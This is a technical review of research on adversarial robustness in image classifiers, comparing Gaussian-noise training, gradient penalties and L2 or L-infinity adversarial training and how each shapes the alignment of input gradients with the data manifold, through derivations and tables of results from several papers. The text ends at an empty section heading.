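Gaussian noise and L2 attacks treat every direction in pixel space alike, so it is not obvious that training with them should make a classifier flatter off the manifold than along it. The explanation that Srinivas and colleagues offer is that the classification loss does distinguish between directions. They work it out for a direct penalty on the squared gradient, which splits into two parts because the on-manifold and off-manifold gradients are perpendicular:

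λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖².

All training images lie on the manifold, and a classifier's output must change along it to give different images different labels, so reducing g_on eventually raises the classification loss. Reducing g_off does not raise the loss, so training should remove it first. If this is right, a classifier's training loss should rise and its accuracy on new images should fall once it starts to become flatter along the manifold.

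A small calculation shows the order of events. Put the images of class +1 at (1, 0) and those of class −1 at (−1, 0), so that the manifold is the first axis. Fit a linear classifier w·x to the labels with squared error plus λ‖w‖². The best on-manifold weight is 1/(1 + λ). The best off-manifold weight is zero for any λ above zero, but gradient descent only shrinks its starting value by the factor exp(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With t = 100:

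- At λ = 0.001, the off-manifold weight keeps 82% of its starting value and the on-manifold weight is 0.999.
- At λ = 0.1, the off-manifold weight has practically vanished and the on-manifold weight is 0.91.
- At λ = 10, the on-manifold weight has shrunk to 0.09.

Even in this simple case, weak regularisation leaves an off-manifold gradient, because training stops before that gradient disappears. Some of it can also remain in a network because the argument assumes that a model can adjust its on-manifold and off-manifold behaviour separately, and a network uses the same weights for both.

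The argument for the gradient penalty also applies to noise training, whose leading term is a squared L2 length too, and to L2 attacks with small changes. It doesn't apply to L-infinity attacks, because their L1 penalty doesn't split into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. In the linear problem, an L-infinity attack produced a gradient that pointed partly off the line containing all the images.

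The manifold may matter less to this argument than it seems to. Training flattens the classifier along any direction where sensitivity adds more to the penalty than it removes from the classification loss. The data has no spread in directions off the manifold, so training flattens those first. As the noise grows, it also flattens directions with a small spread, like the faint feature in the two-feature problem. On this view, there is no sharp line between leaving the manifold and moving along a thin part of it.

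### The four losses and the measurements

For the main experiments, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four losses, varying the strength of each. They trained each network for 200 passes through the data, and their curves show the average and spread over 10 random seeds.

| Training method | Loss | What they varied | Leading effect for small perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
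| Gradient penalty | L(x, y) + λ‖∇f(x)‖² | λ | Penalty on the squared gradient |
| Smoothness penalty | L(x, y) + λ E‖f(x + v) − f(x)‖² | λ, at a fixed σ | The same, with strength λσ² |
| Gaussian noise | E[ L(x + v, y) ] | σ | Penalty on the squared gradients of the log-probabilities |
| L2 attacks | max L(x + δ, y) | ε | Penalty on the length of the loss gradient |

The four losses are closely related, as the last column shows. The gradient penalty and the smoothness penalty are nearly the same for small noise, because f(x + v) − f(x) is then approximately the derivative applied to v. All four losses limit the L2 length of some gradient, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated methods would be.

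They call the third method randomized smoothing, but the training loss they give is plain noise training, with one noise level applied to every image. They take the gradient of the network's outputs before the softmax and describe no averaging over noisy copies at this step. The experiment therefore seems to cover the case missing from Kaur and colleagues' work, the gradient of a noise-trained network without noise at test time. It is also a demanding case, because training with noise on every image led to σ-overfitting. The smoothness penalty avoids that problem because its loss includes the clean image.

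To separate on-manifold from off-manifold changes, they trained an autoencoder that compresses each CIFAR-10 image to 128 numbers. At each image, the directions in which the reconstruction can move give a 128-dimensional estimate of the tangent space within the 3,072-dimensional input space. They projected random vectors onto this tangent space or onto the space perpendicular to it, then added them to the image at a fixed size of about 10% of the input. They measured the classifier's sensitivity as the sum of the absolute changes in its outputs.

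To measure alignment, they compared the input gradient with the score, as estimated by a diffusion model. Such a model contains a denoiser D(x, σ), which estimates the clean image behind a noisy one, and the score follows from it as

∇log p(x, σ) = (D(x, σ) − x)/σ².

They used σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 1.2 for ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, both on the diffusion models' own scale. They chose these noise levels before the comparison because the resulting pictures of the score looked best. They measured the similarity between gradient and score with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two pictures produce in AlexNet, an older image classifier. Lower LPIPS means more similar pictures, so they plotted one minus LPIPS.

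This replaces a person's visual judgement of a gradient with a number that anyone can recompute. But the number measures resemblance to one reference picture, and three features of the comparison affect its meaning.

The ideal gradient is blank on distractor pixels and the score is not, so a perfect classifier could get less than a perfect mark.

LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity well for ordinary images, but a gradient picture has positive and negative values and no natural brightness. The experiment does not show whether LPIPS also agrees with people on gradient pictures.

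The main CIFAR-10 comparison used a diffusion model that ignores class labels, together with the summed gradients of all ten logits. This sum is ten times the gradient of the average logit. The noise and adversarial losses don't constrain that average, so the teapot from the first section could appear in its gradient. Repeating the comparison with a single class's logit and a class-conditional diffusion model gave the same pattern. But a single logit also contains the unconstrained average, so robust training must act on the average indirectly, presumably by changing the features from which the network computes all ten logits.

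### The rise and fall of similarity

As training strength increased on CIFAR-10, the networks went through the same sequence of changes. With little or no regularisation, they were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than to changes along it. Stronger training steadily lowered the off-manifold sensitivity, while the on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Beyond some strength, the on-manifold sensitivity also fell and accuracy dropped steeply with it, as the argument from the loss predicted. The similarity between gradient and score rose gradually, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined.

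Srinivas and colleagues divide this sequence into three regimes.

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Falling, but still high | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below the on-manifold sensitivity | Roughly constant | High | Around its peak |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

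For all four training methods, the paper's pictures of CIFAR-10 gradients look like static at first, then show recognisable objects, and then no longer look aligned. On full-size ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness across ready-made ResNet-18 networks, all adversarially trained. On the 64 × 64 version, networks were trained against attacks strong enough to reach the excessive regime, where accuracy and similarity both declined, so the decline after the peak is not limited to small images. Neither ImageNet experiment included noise-trained networks, so the paper compares noise with attacks only on CIFAR-10.

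The peaks of the similarity curves would be the best place to look for a difference between the two methods, because their heights are on the same scale, while the strength parameters σ and ε measure different things. If noise training could never bring gradients as close to the score as L2 attacks do, however well one tuned σ, the methods would differ in something other than strength. Srinivas and colleagues discuss the common shape of the curves but don't tabulate the peak heights or test whether they differ between methods, so their conclusion concerns only the shape.

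The fall in similarity at high strength is harder to explain than the rise. In the calculation with two weights, strong regularisation shortens the gradient but leaves its direction exactly on the manifold, so a rescaled picture of it would look the same. In the two-feature problem, the weights steadily approached the difference between the class averages as σ grew.

One possible explanation is that an excessively regularised network has learned the classes badly, so its gradient contains little information about them. Another is a mismatch of scale. Kaur and colleagues' pictures showed that noise training at a higher σ gives gradients made of larger structures, whereas the reference score kept one noise level throughout. The peak could then mark the network whose gradients are about as coarse as the reference, and it would move if the diffusion model used a different σ. Kaur and colleagues'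 most coherent pictures came from the network trained with the most noise, which was also their least accurate. That fits a mismatch of scale better, although their σ of 1.0 may not have been excessive, because ImageNet images are much larger than CIFAR-10 images. Repeating the LPIPS comparison at several diffusion noise levels would help to decide between the explanations.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that benchmarks should stop rewarding every increase in robustness, because a classifier more robust than the ideal one must be ignoring real differences between classes.

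### How far off the manifold the gradients still point

In the theorem, ρ is a share of the gradient's squared length, but the experiment compares a random off-manifold change with a random on-manifold change, apparently of equal length. The theorem's quantity and the experiment's differ by a large factor on CIFAR-10 because the estimated manifold has 128 dimensions and its complement has 2,944, 23 times as many. A random off-manifold vector spreads its length over all 2,944 dimensions, so each direction receives much less than in an on-manifold vector of the same length.

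Suppose the output responds linearly, and let r be the ratio of off-manifold to on-manifold sensitivity at equal length. Then

‖g_off‖² / ‖g_on‖² = 23r².

| Measured ratio r | Share of the gradient's squared length off the manifold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.21 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 19% |

A gradient that points in a random direction has r = 1. An ordinary network starts above that value, so a larger share of its gradient lies off the manifold than a random vector's would. This agrees with the linear problem, in which the clean classifier put its largest weights on the directions with the least spread. When the two sensitivity curves cross, most of the gradient still lies off the manifold. Half of the gradient lies on the manifold only when the classifier is about five times less sensitive off the manifold than along it.

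So "less sensitive off the manifold than along it" can describe anything from gradients hardly better than random to gradients almost entirely on the manifold. Similarity to the score may well rise as g_off shrinks, but the crossing point has no special meaning for the gradient's direction.

By the same arithmetic, a random off-manifold change moves the output by about ‖g_off‖/54 per unit of length, while an attacker who chooses the best off-manifold direction gets the full ‖g_off‖. A classifier can therefore be very robust to random changes off the manifold and still be vulnerable to chosen ones. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* reports such a vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Its method projects each image onto a low-dimensional approximation of the data manifold before classifying it. Classifiers without the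 projection were vulnerable to some perturbations perpendicular to the manifold, which the projecting classifier could provably withstand.

The estimate of 128 dimensions is another source of error, since an autoencoder's tangent space depends on the size chosen for its compressed code. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the natural images of a single CIFAR-10 class have only about 20 dimensions. The images of all ten classes together could vary in more ways, but if the true number is closer to 20 than to 128, many of the 128 "on-manifold" directions lead away from natural images.

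### Whether one curve implies one cause

Noise training and adversarial training with L2 attacks both raise the gradients' similarity to the score, and both lower off-manifold sensitivity at first. A shared cause would produce this pattern, but so would two different causes that each help as training gets stronger and do damage when it gets too strong. The pattern is common because almost any regulariser works best at an intermediate strength.

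The correlation between off-manifold robustness and alignment has a similar weakness. Both change as training strength increases, so they would correlate even if neither influenced the other. Comparing networks with the same training strength and accuracy but different off-manifold sensitivities would give stronger evidence. The excessive regime offers a partial test, because gradients there no longer look aligned. If those networks remain far less sensitive off the manifold than along it, their gradients still lie mostly on the manifold, so lying on the manifold would not be enough for alignment.

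Each comparison was also between a network and the score, not between two networks. Two gradients can be equally similar to the score and quite different from each other. For example, if each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the score, their cosine similarity with each other can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Measuring the similarity between the gradients of a noise-trained and an adversarially trained network on the same images, with each network trained at its own best strength, would address the question directly. Two noise-trained networks with different random seeds could provide the baseline.

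Srinivas and colleagues have strong experimental evidence that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, but no rigorous proof. They acknowledge this gap, the largest in their explanation, and suggest that the argument from the loss might become a proof under simplifying assumptions about the model. A proof for the gradient penalty would probably carry over to noise training at small σ, but it would not explain why noise training works in practice at noise levels where the expansion behind the penalty fails.

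On CIFAR-10, a network trained with noise and without attacks had gradients that resembled an independent estimate of the score. A network trained with a direct gradient penalty did too, which supports the explanation based on a shared penalty. Because the noise-trained networks apparently needed no averaging at test time, averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation for their aligned gradients.

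### Robust networks in 2026

Recent studies of the geometry of robust networks have not yet filled the gap in evidence on Gaussian-noise training. Salvatore and colleagues studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks, one ordinary and 17 from a public ranking of robustness to L-infinity attacks. For each class, they examined the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. They sampled this set by starting from random static and following the gradient of the class's log-probability until the network's confidence passed 90%.

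The participation ratio measures the size of each set of samples. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. It equals the number of directions when all have the same variance and is smaller when a few account for most of it. For the ordinary network the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the samples looked like noise. For natural images it was about 10. More robust networks had lower ratios, averaging about 250 for the best.

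The samples became recognisable only at the far end of this range. A network that correctly classified 43% of images under attack produced nothing a person could identify, while one that classified 71% correctly produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. This iterated form of alignment, from a difficult starting point, seems to need much more robustness than alignment of a single gradient.

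The two experiments increase robustness in different ways, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the finding that similarity peaks at intermediate strength. Srinivas and colleagues strengthened one training method until accuracy collapsed. The networks at the top of the public ranking were also trained on images generated by diffusion models, so they may have become more robust without entering the excessive regime.

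A low participation ratio is compatible with off-manifold robustness, although the smaller sets also seem to fit poorly with it. If a classifier ignored every off-manifold change, it would still be sure that a cat image showed a cat after any amount of off-manifold noise was added, so the set of confident cats would extend in almost every direction. But the ratio can be low even when samples vary in thousands of directions. For example, a cloud of samples with variance 20 in 20 directions and variance 1/12, that of uniform random pixels, in 3,000 others has a ratio of only about 53. The ratio may therefore have fallen because robust gradients push images a long way in a few directions, while the starting noise remains in all the others.

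Salvatore and colleagues also compared the main directions of variation in these sets with those of natural images. Even for the most robust networks, the overlap was only slightly greater than chance. This counts against a strong version of the shared-geometry claim, that robust networks learn the surface natural images lie on. However, the comparison concerns how confident images vary, not the gradients at natural images.

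In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) wanted to change an image step by step until a classifier assigns it to another class, in a way that people would find meaningful. They measured distances between images with the internal features of adversarially trained ImageNet networks, partly because earlier studies had found that robust networks have aligned gradients. With an ordinary network's features, they argue, these steps can lead to an adversarial example. They did not try a noise-trained network's features, so their work does not show whether noise training produces an equally useful measure of distance.

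## Two derivations of alignment, and a test that rewards alignment directly

Srinivas and colleagues measured how closely gradients come to resemble the score, but did not prove that training should have this effect. Pang and colleagues started from each method's training loss and derived a term that contains the network's input gradient and a gradient of the data distribution. They called both results "gradient alignment". The derivations hold up, but the shared name is misleading because the two terms have different targets and the noise term pushes the gradient away from alignment.

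Below, p(y|x) is the true probability of class y given image x, and q(y|x) is the network's probability.

### The formula for attacks

Ordinary adversarial training compares the network's prediction at an attacked image x′ with the right answer for the original image x. Pang and colleagues object that the true class probabilities also change a little between x and x′. They therefore defined a self-consistent robust error, which makes the comparison at x′:

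ordinary adversarial error: E[ max D( p(·|x), q(·|x′) ) ]

self-consistent robust error: E[ max D( p(·|x′), q(·|x′) ) ]

D measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities, and x′ ranges over all images within the attack size ε of x. A classifier that gives the true probabilities has a self-consistent error of zero, but it does not always have the lowest possible ordinary error.

Their theorem takes D to be the sum of the absolute differences. It assumes that the network gives the most likely class, c, too low a probability and every other class too high a one. For small ε, the argument has three steps:

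1. Moving the image by δ changes the difference for class c by (∇p(c|x) − ∇q(c|x))·δ.
2. Probabilities add up to one, so the differences for the other classes together change by the same amount. The total change is twice the amount in step 1.
3. An attacker who can move the image by at most ε therefore raises the total by at most 2ε times the dual norm of the difference between the two gradients.

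This gives

self-consistent error ≈ clean error + 2ε E‖∇p(c|x) − ∇q(c|x)‖.

Lowering this error pulls the network's gradient towards the gradient of the true class probability, in both length and direction. That would be strong support for the claim of a shared target, if anyone trained networks on this error. Nobody does so for photographs, because it requires the true probabilities around each image. In the ordinary error the true probabilities stay fixed at x, and the same three steps give

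ordinary error ≈ clean error + 2ε E‖∇q(c|x)‖.

The true gradient has dropped out, and what remains is a plain penalty on the size of the network's gradient.

Pang and colleagues connect the two errors only through bounds. They prove that the self-consistent error differs from a constant C by at most √(2R), where R is the ordinary adversarial error measured with the usual logarithmic loss. C is the largest change in the true probabilities within distance ε of an image, averaged over images. They argue that early in training, when the self-consistent error is above C, lowering R also lowers the self-consistent error.

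The bound can't guarantee much alignment, though. With two classes and small ε, C is about 2ε E‖∇p(c|x)‖, which is also the self-consistent error of a network that predicts perfectly at every image but has zero gradient there. The bound never falls below C, so such a network could satisfy it even if it equaled C.

The paper shows the consequence in a small experiment, which trains a network on images that consist of a single number, with known class probabilities. The self-consistent error fell for about the first 100 training steps, then rose while the ordinary error, the training objective, kept falling. The difference between the two gradients also shrank in the early phase. If large networks behave like this, their gradients should be closest to the true ones at some point before training ends.

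Pang and colleagues note that the assumption about class c holds automatically if we treat the labels as certain. But a probability of 1 can't rise, so if the true probability of class c is 1 at an image, the gradient of that probability is zero there, and the alignment term becomes the plain gradient penalty again.

### The formula for noise

The theorem for noise applies to the loss that noise training really uses. Let τ = σ² be the variance of the noise, and let p_τ(x|y) be the density of noisy images from class y. The loss is

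R(τ) = −E_y ∫ p_τ(x|y) log q(y|x) dx.

To find how fast it changes with τ:

1. Adding noise spreads the density out in the same way that heat spreads through a metal. The diffusion equation describes this as ∂p_τ/∂τ = ½Δp_τ, where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels. The loss therefore changes at the rate −½ E_y ∫ Δp_τ(x|y) log q(y|x) dx.
2. Integration by parts moves one derivative from the density to log q and reverses the sign, which gives ½ E_y ∫ ∇p_τ(x|y)·∇log q(y|x) dx. This step assumes that the density vanishes far away.
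3. Since ∇p_τ = p_τ ∇log p_τ, the integral is an average over noisy images:

dR/dτ = ½ E[ ∇log q(y|x) · ∇log p_τ(x|y) ].

The term in brackets is the dot product of the network's gradient and the class score. The paper's σ is the variance τ, so weak noise raises the loss in proportion to the square of its standard deviation.

The sign of the dot product matters more. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the dot product down and turns the network's gradient towards the opposite direction from the score. Pang and colleagues themselves describe the gradient as encouraged to match the direction of −∇log p(x|y). But the score points towards more typical images of the class. If this pull were the reason for the aligned gradients, following the gradient towards "terrier" should make a picture less like a typical terrier, and Kaur and colleagues found the opposite.

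A second integration by parts turns the right-hand side into the curvature penalty from the small-noise expansion, now at any noise level:

−½ E[ Δ log q(y|x) ].

To see what this term does, suppose that the images of a class follow a standard normal distribution in one dimension and that log q = −½ax² for some positive a, so the network is most confident at the centre of the class. The gradient of log q is −ax and the score is −x. Both point towards the centre, and their average dot product is a. Noise training lowers the loss by reducing a, which flattens the peak in confidence. Its purpose isn't to reverse the gradient, although the term alone would keep falling if a became negative and confidence became lowest at the centre.

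By Bayes' rule, the class score is ∇log p(y|x) + ∇log p(x). For a classifier with the true class probabilities, the ∇log p(x) term contributes nothing to the dot product when we average over the labels at each image, because the class probabilities always add up to one. At zero noise, this leaves the average of ‖∇log p(y|x)‖². An ideal classifier's gradient therefore already agrees with the class score on average, and a little noise in training reduces this agreement by making the gradient shorter. This is another derivation of the small-perturbation penalty from the two-feature problem.

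Pang and colleagues also show how to reverse the sign of the alignment term, by subtracting the noisy loss from a multiple of the clean loss, so that the term pulls the gradient towards the score. But a network can lower this modified loss by doing badly on noisy images, so in this formula agreement with the score conflicts with robustness to noise.

| | Formula for attacks | Formula for noise |
|---|---|---|
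| Loss it describes | Self-consistent robust error | The loss used in noise training |
| Data gradient in the formula | Gradient of the true class probability | Score of the noisy images in the class |
| Form | Length of a difference | Dot product |
| Lowest when | The two gradients are equal | The network's gradient opposes the score |

The formulas therefore describe different kinds of alignment. Even the formula for noise can't describe a perfect match, as Pang and colleagues point out. A network's probabilities add up to one at every image, so their gradients add up to zero. If the classes are equally common, the gradients of the class densities add up to a multiple of ∇p(x), which is generally not zero, so the network's gradients can't match all of them or all of their negatives.

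### The two ideal classifiers

The classifier that minimises the noise loss gives a better explanation of alignment than the rate at which the loss changes. In the ideal case described earlier, this classifier gives the true class probabilities for noisy images, p_τ(y|x), whose gradient is

∇log p_τ(y|x) = ∇log p_τ(x|y) − ∇log p_τ(x).

Both scores are at the training noise level, and the class score now has a positive sign. Gaussian noise can reach any point in pixel space, so the loss determines this gradient everywhere, at least in principle. (A real network sees very few noisy images close to a clean one, as the experiments on overfitting to one noise level showed.)

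Adversarial training has no comparable target. The ordinary loss encourages the network to give the same answer throughout the ball around each image. Pang and colleagues argue that this makes the classifier too smooth, and that its outputs generally differ from the true probabilities even with unlimited data. In their one-dimensional example, a network trained on 60,000 pairs until it stopped changing still did not match the true probabilities. They add that an exact solution is hard to derive even for simple distributions.

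One case can be solved by hand. Suppose that images are spread evenly along a line, and that class +1 has probability 0.9 everywhere to the right of zero and 0.1 everywhere to the left. Let the attack size be 1. An attacker can move any image between 0 and 2, and the image two units to its left, to the point halfway between them. The best prediction there is 0.9 for the first image and 0.1 for the second, so the best compromise is 0.5. The ideal adversarially trained classifier therefore outputs 0.5 from −1 to 1, 0.9 to the right of this strip and 0.1 to the left. Its gradient is zero except at the two jumps.

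With noise of σ = 1, the ideal noise-trained classifier outputs 0.1 + 0.8Φ(x). This rises smoothly and is steepest at x = 0, the true boundary between the classes, where its slope is 0.32. The ideal adversarially trained classifier has zero gradient there.

This difference does not appear in the two-feature problem because its classes are Gaussian. There, training with noise and training against L2 attacks of matching size produce the same classifier, including its probabilities. That agreement depends on the shape of the two class distributions, so it is weak evidence about photographs.

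Photographs may be closer to another simple case, in which every image within ε of a training image certainly belongs to the same class. The adversarial loss is then lowest for a classifier that is completely certain throughout each ε-ball, so the gradient of its probabilities is zero there. Since a zero gradient has no direction to align, the aligned gradients of real adversarially trained networks would then come from how a limited network approaches this ideal.

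Some indirect evidence suggests that the excess smoothness affects real networks. In a common variant of adversarial training, Pang and colleagues replaced the logarithmic loss with squared error, which their bounds favour. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images rose from 81.5% to 83.5%, while accuracy under L-infinity attacks stayed about the same, at 49.4% compared with 49.1%. They did not measure whether the gradients changed.

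### Rewarding aligned gradients without attacks

Pang and colleagues also tried to estimate the true gradient directly, by subtracting one estimated score from another during training, but they abandoned this because the estimates were too variable. A year later Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, computed the same kind of difference in advance and used it as a training target. They wanted to know whether a classifier becomes robust if training rewards only aligned gradients.

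Their loss adds a second term to the usual one:

L(x, y) + λ Σⱼ [ 1 − cos( ∇fⱼ(x), gⱼ(x) ) ].

Here fⱼ is the logit for class j, gⱼ(x) is a target gradient for that class, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the logit's gradient and its target. The cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, so this term doesn't directly penalise large gradients. The network trains on the original images with the usual random crops and flips, and never on noisy or attacked images. Because every logit has its own target, the loss also removes most of the network's freedom to add a teapot to every logit's gradient.

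The targets came from four sources:

- **One image:** the difference between the current image and one arbitrary training image of the target class.
- **Class mean:** the same, with the average image of the class.
- **Nearest neighbour:** the same, with the most similar image from a limited sample of the class.
- **Score difference:** the class score minus the score of all images, as estimated by a diffusion model at a medium noise level. If the noise is too weak, the two scores are nearly identical. If it is too strong, the difference has little to do with the image.

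The score difference is the gradient of the ideal noise-trained classifier, up to the way diffusion models rescale images. The network in this experiment was never trained on Gaussian noise, but its targets came from a model trained to remove it.

Ganz and colleagues tested robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly.

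| Training | Clean | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 | L-infinity attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to score difference | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| L2 adversarial | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| L-infinity adversarial | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

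All four targets, even the crude ones, made the network much more robust. The score difference worked best and came fairly close to adversarial training under L2 attacks. The gains were larger for L2 attacks than for L-infinity attacks, which Ganz and colleagues suggest is because the cosine is a Euclidean measure. The linear problem similarly separated noise and L2 attacks from L-infinity attacks.

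They repeated the comparison with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and with ResNet-18 on two other datasets. One of these, STL, has larger images (96 × 96 pixels) but only 5,000 of them for training. For STL they reduced the L-infinity limit to 4/255.

| Network and data | Training | Clean | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
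| | Score difference | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| | L2 adversarial | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| | L-infinity adversarial | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-18, STL | Ordinary | 82.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Score difference | 74.8% | 66.0% | 43.5% |
| | L2 adversarial | 55.0% | 46.0% | 23.3% |
| | L-infinity adversarial | 54.9% | 46.3% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 74.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Score difference | 55.9% | 29.3% | 8.2% |
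| | L2 adversarial | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.0% |
| | L-infinity adversarial | 52.9% | 26.3% | 14.6% |

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, the score difference raised accuracy under L2 attack from 2.4% to 25.2%, but the paper has no adversarially trained network for comparison. The effect also appeared in networks without convolutions. The accuracy of an MLP-Mixer, which consists of fully connected layers, rose from 0.5% to 36.0% under L2 attack on CIFAR-10.

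The comparisons with adversarial training probably make the new method look better than it is. Ganz and colleagues trained their adversarial baselines with the same learning rate and other settings as their own networks. Their ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity attacks reached 37.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues reached 48.4% with the same architecture, dataset and attack size, and about the same accuracy on clean images. The score-difference network's 24.0% is about half that. Adversarial training also does badly with little data and on transformers trained from scratch, which helps explain the large gaps in the second table. None of this affects the central finding that accuracy under L2 attack rises from 0% to between 42% and 55%.

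The aligned network was more accurate than the adversarially trained ones against L2 attacks at ε = 1, reaching 30.4% compared with 18.8% for the network trained on L2 attacks at ε = 0.5. Ganz and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training at ε = 1 would have done better still, but with much lower clean accuracy.

### From direction to robustness

The geometry from the previous section may explain why rewarding only the gradient's direction makes a network robust, even though the distance to a flat decision boundary depends on the gradient's length. For example, a gradient of (3, 4) whose first component runs along the data manifold has length 5. Removing the second component leaves the output unchanged for every image on the manifold but cuts the length to 3. With the same lead over the rival class, a flat boundary is then 5/3 times as far away. Rewarding the correct direction can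 therefore shorten the gradient without any penalty on length.

A toy experiment by Ganz and colleagues fits this account. They placed two classes at alternating positions along a straight line in the plane, then trained one small network with the nearest-neighbour target and one without it. The difference between two points on the line lies along the line, so this target rewards gradients that follow the manifold exactly. Both networks classified every test point correctly, but under an L2 attack the ordinary network got 0% right and the aligned one 75.5%. The ordinary network's decision boundary ran very close to the data. Comparing gradient lengths in the CIFAR-10 networks would show whether the same thing happens with photographs.

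The CIFAR-10 networks also link the two forms of alignment. The loss rewarded the alignment of a single gradient at each training image, and when Ganz and colleagues followed the networks' gradients for many steps, recognisable features of a target class appeared. When they raised λ, these features became more distinct and robustness increased. They judged the features by eye.

### What a link in both directions can show

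If robust training leads to aligned gradients and training for aligned gradients leads to robustness, the two properties are closely connected. This rules out the simple explanation that alignment is a by-product of training on attacked images, because the networks trained for aligned gradients were not trained on any. Work by Kaur and colleagues had already made that explanation unlikely.

It is much weaker evidence about whether noise training and adversarial training align gradients for the same reason. Both methods might make a network robust by shortening its gradient, with alignment following from that. Alternatively, noise training might teach the network the score difference directly, since that is the gradient of its ideal classifier, and robustness might follow from alignment. Adversarial training might instead produce robustness first, with alignment following from it. Either account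 would produce a link between alignment and robustness in both directions.

The results with different targets also weaken the claim that both methods drive gradients towards the same target. Training every "horse" gradient to point towards one arbitrary photograph of a horse gave 46.6% accuracy under L2 attack, even though the photograph is a poor estimate of the true gradient. Robustness evidently doesn't require one particular gradient, so two equally robust networks could have very different gradients. However, using the score difference as the target gave a better result, which suggests that more accurate targets help.

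In a last experiment, Ganz and colleagues added the alignment term to L2 adversarial training, and accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% under L2 attacks and from 19.6% to 23.5% under L-infinity attacks. When they added it to a stronger method that trains on L-infinity attacks, with a larger network, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 45.8% under L-infinity attacks and from 57.4% to 62.7% under L2 attacks. Adversarial training therefore leaves room to improve the gradients, and doing so mostly increases robustness in the norm not used in training.

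The paper does not include a noise-trained network. Adding the same term to noise training would be informative, because a noise-trained network's ideal gradient at a matching noise level is already the score difference. If the term had almost no effect with noise training but still helped with adversarial training, the two methods would be producing different gradients.

### Gradients that copy the image

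*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes another way for a gradient to look like the object. It studies datasets with too few examples to trace out a manifold. It proves that, under a limit on the size of the gradients and offsets, the best classifier for such data has logit gradients at each training image that are multiples of the image. Among classifiers that are linear around the image and have limited offsets, this classifier also withstands the largest L2 perturbation. When there is no offset, this is because the distance from x to the boundary w·x = 0 is |w·x|/‖w‖, which is largest when w is parallel to x.

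Such a gradient would look perfectly aligned in a single picture because it reproduces the training image, but it would fail the iterated test. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the correct class is a positive multiple of the image and the gradients for all other classes are negative multiples, so following the "dog" gradient near a photograph of a cat would just fade the cat.

The paper otherwise adds little to the comparison of noise with attacks. Walker and colleagues use small Gaussian perturbations to derive a penalty on squared gradients, the same one Srinivas and colleagues tested. When Walker's team strengthened rotations, shifts and Gaussian noise together in an experiment on 2,000 MNIST digits, the gradients became less similar to the training images, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

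## Random and adversarial perturbations of equal size give different results

Srinivas and colleagues found that noise training and adversarial training changed a network's gradients in similar ways. An experiment from vision research, reported in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), seems to contradict this. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues trained classifiers on adversarial perturbations and, as a control, on random perturbations of the same size. They then made synthetic images from each network and asked people to identify the objects in them. Adversarial training made the images much easier to recognise, but training on random perturbations did not.

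### How to make a metamer

In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two different mixtures of light that both appear yellow. Feather and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. Their model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image in one chosen layer. The two images are not otherwise constrained to match, so their differences show what the network has discarded by that layer. If it has discarded only what people also ignore, people should still recognise the object in the metamer.

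Write A(x) for the list of activations that a natural image x produces in the chosen layer. The procedure starts from a grey image x′ with faint random static (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.05) and changes its pixels to reduce

‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ / ‖A(x)‖.

The network's weights stay fixed. Each of the 24,000 steps moves the image along the gradient of this quantity. A step can cover an L2 distance of at most 1 at first, and this limit halves every 3,000 steps. The total change has no limit.

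Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two tests. On three measures, its activations had to match those of the natural image more closely than the activations of any of a million random pairs of training images matched each other. The network also had to assign both images to the same one of 16 categories. A metamer that is unrecognisable to people is therefore not just a failed optimisation.

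### How metamers differ from aligned gradients

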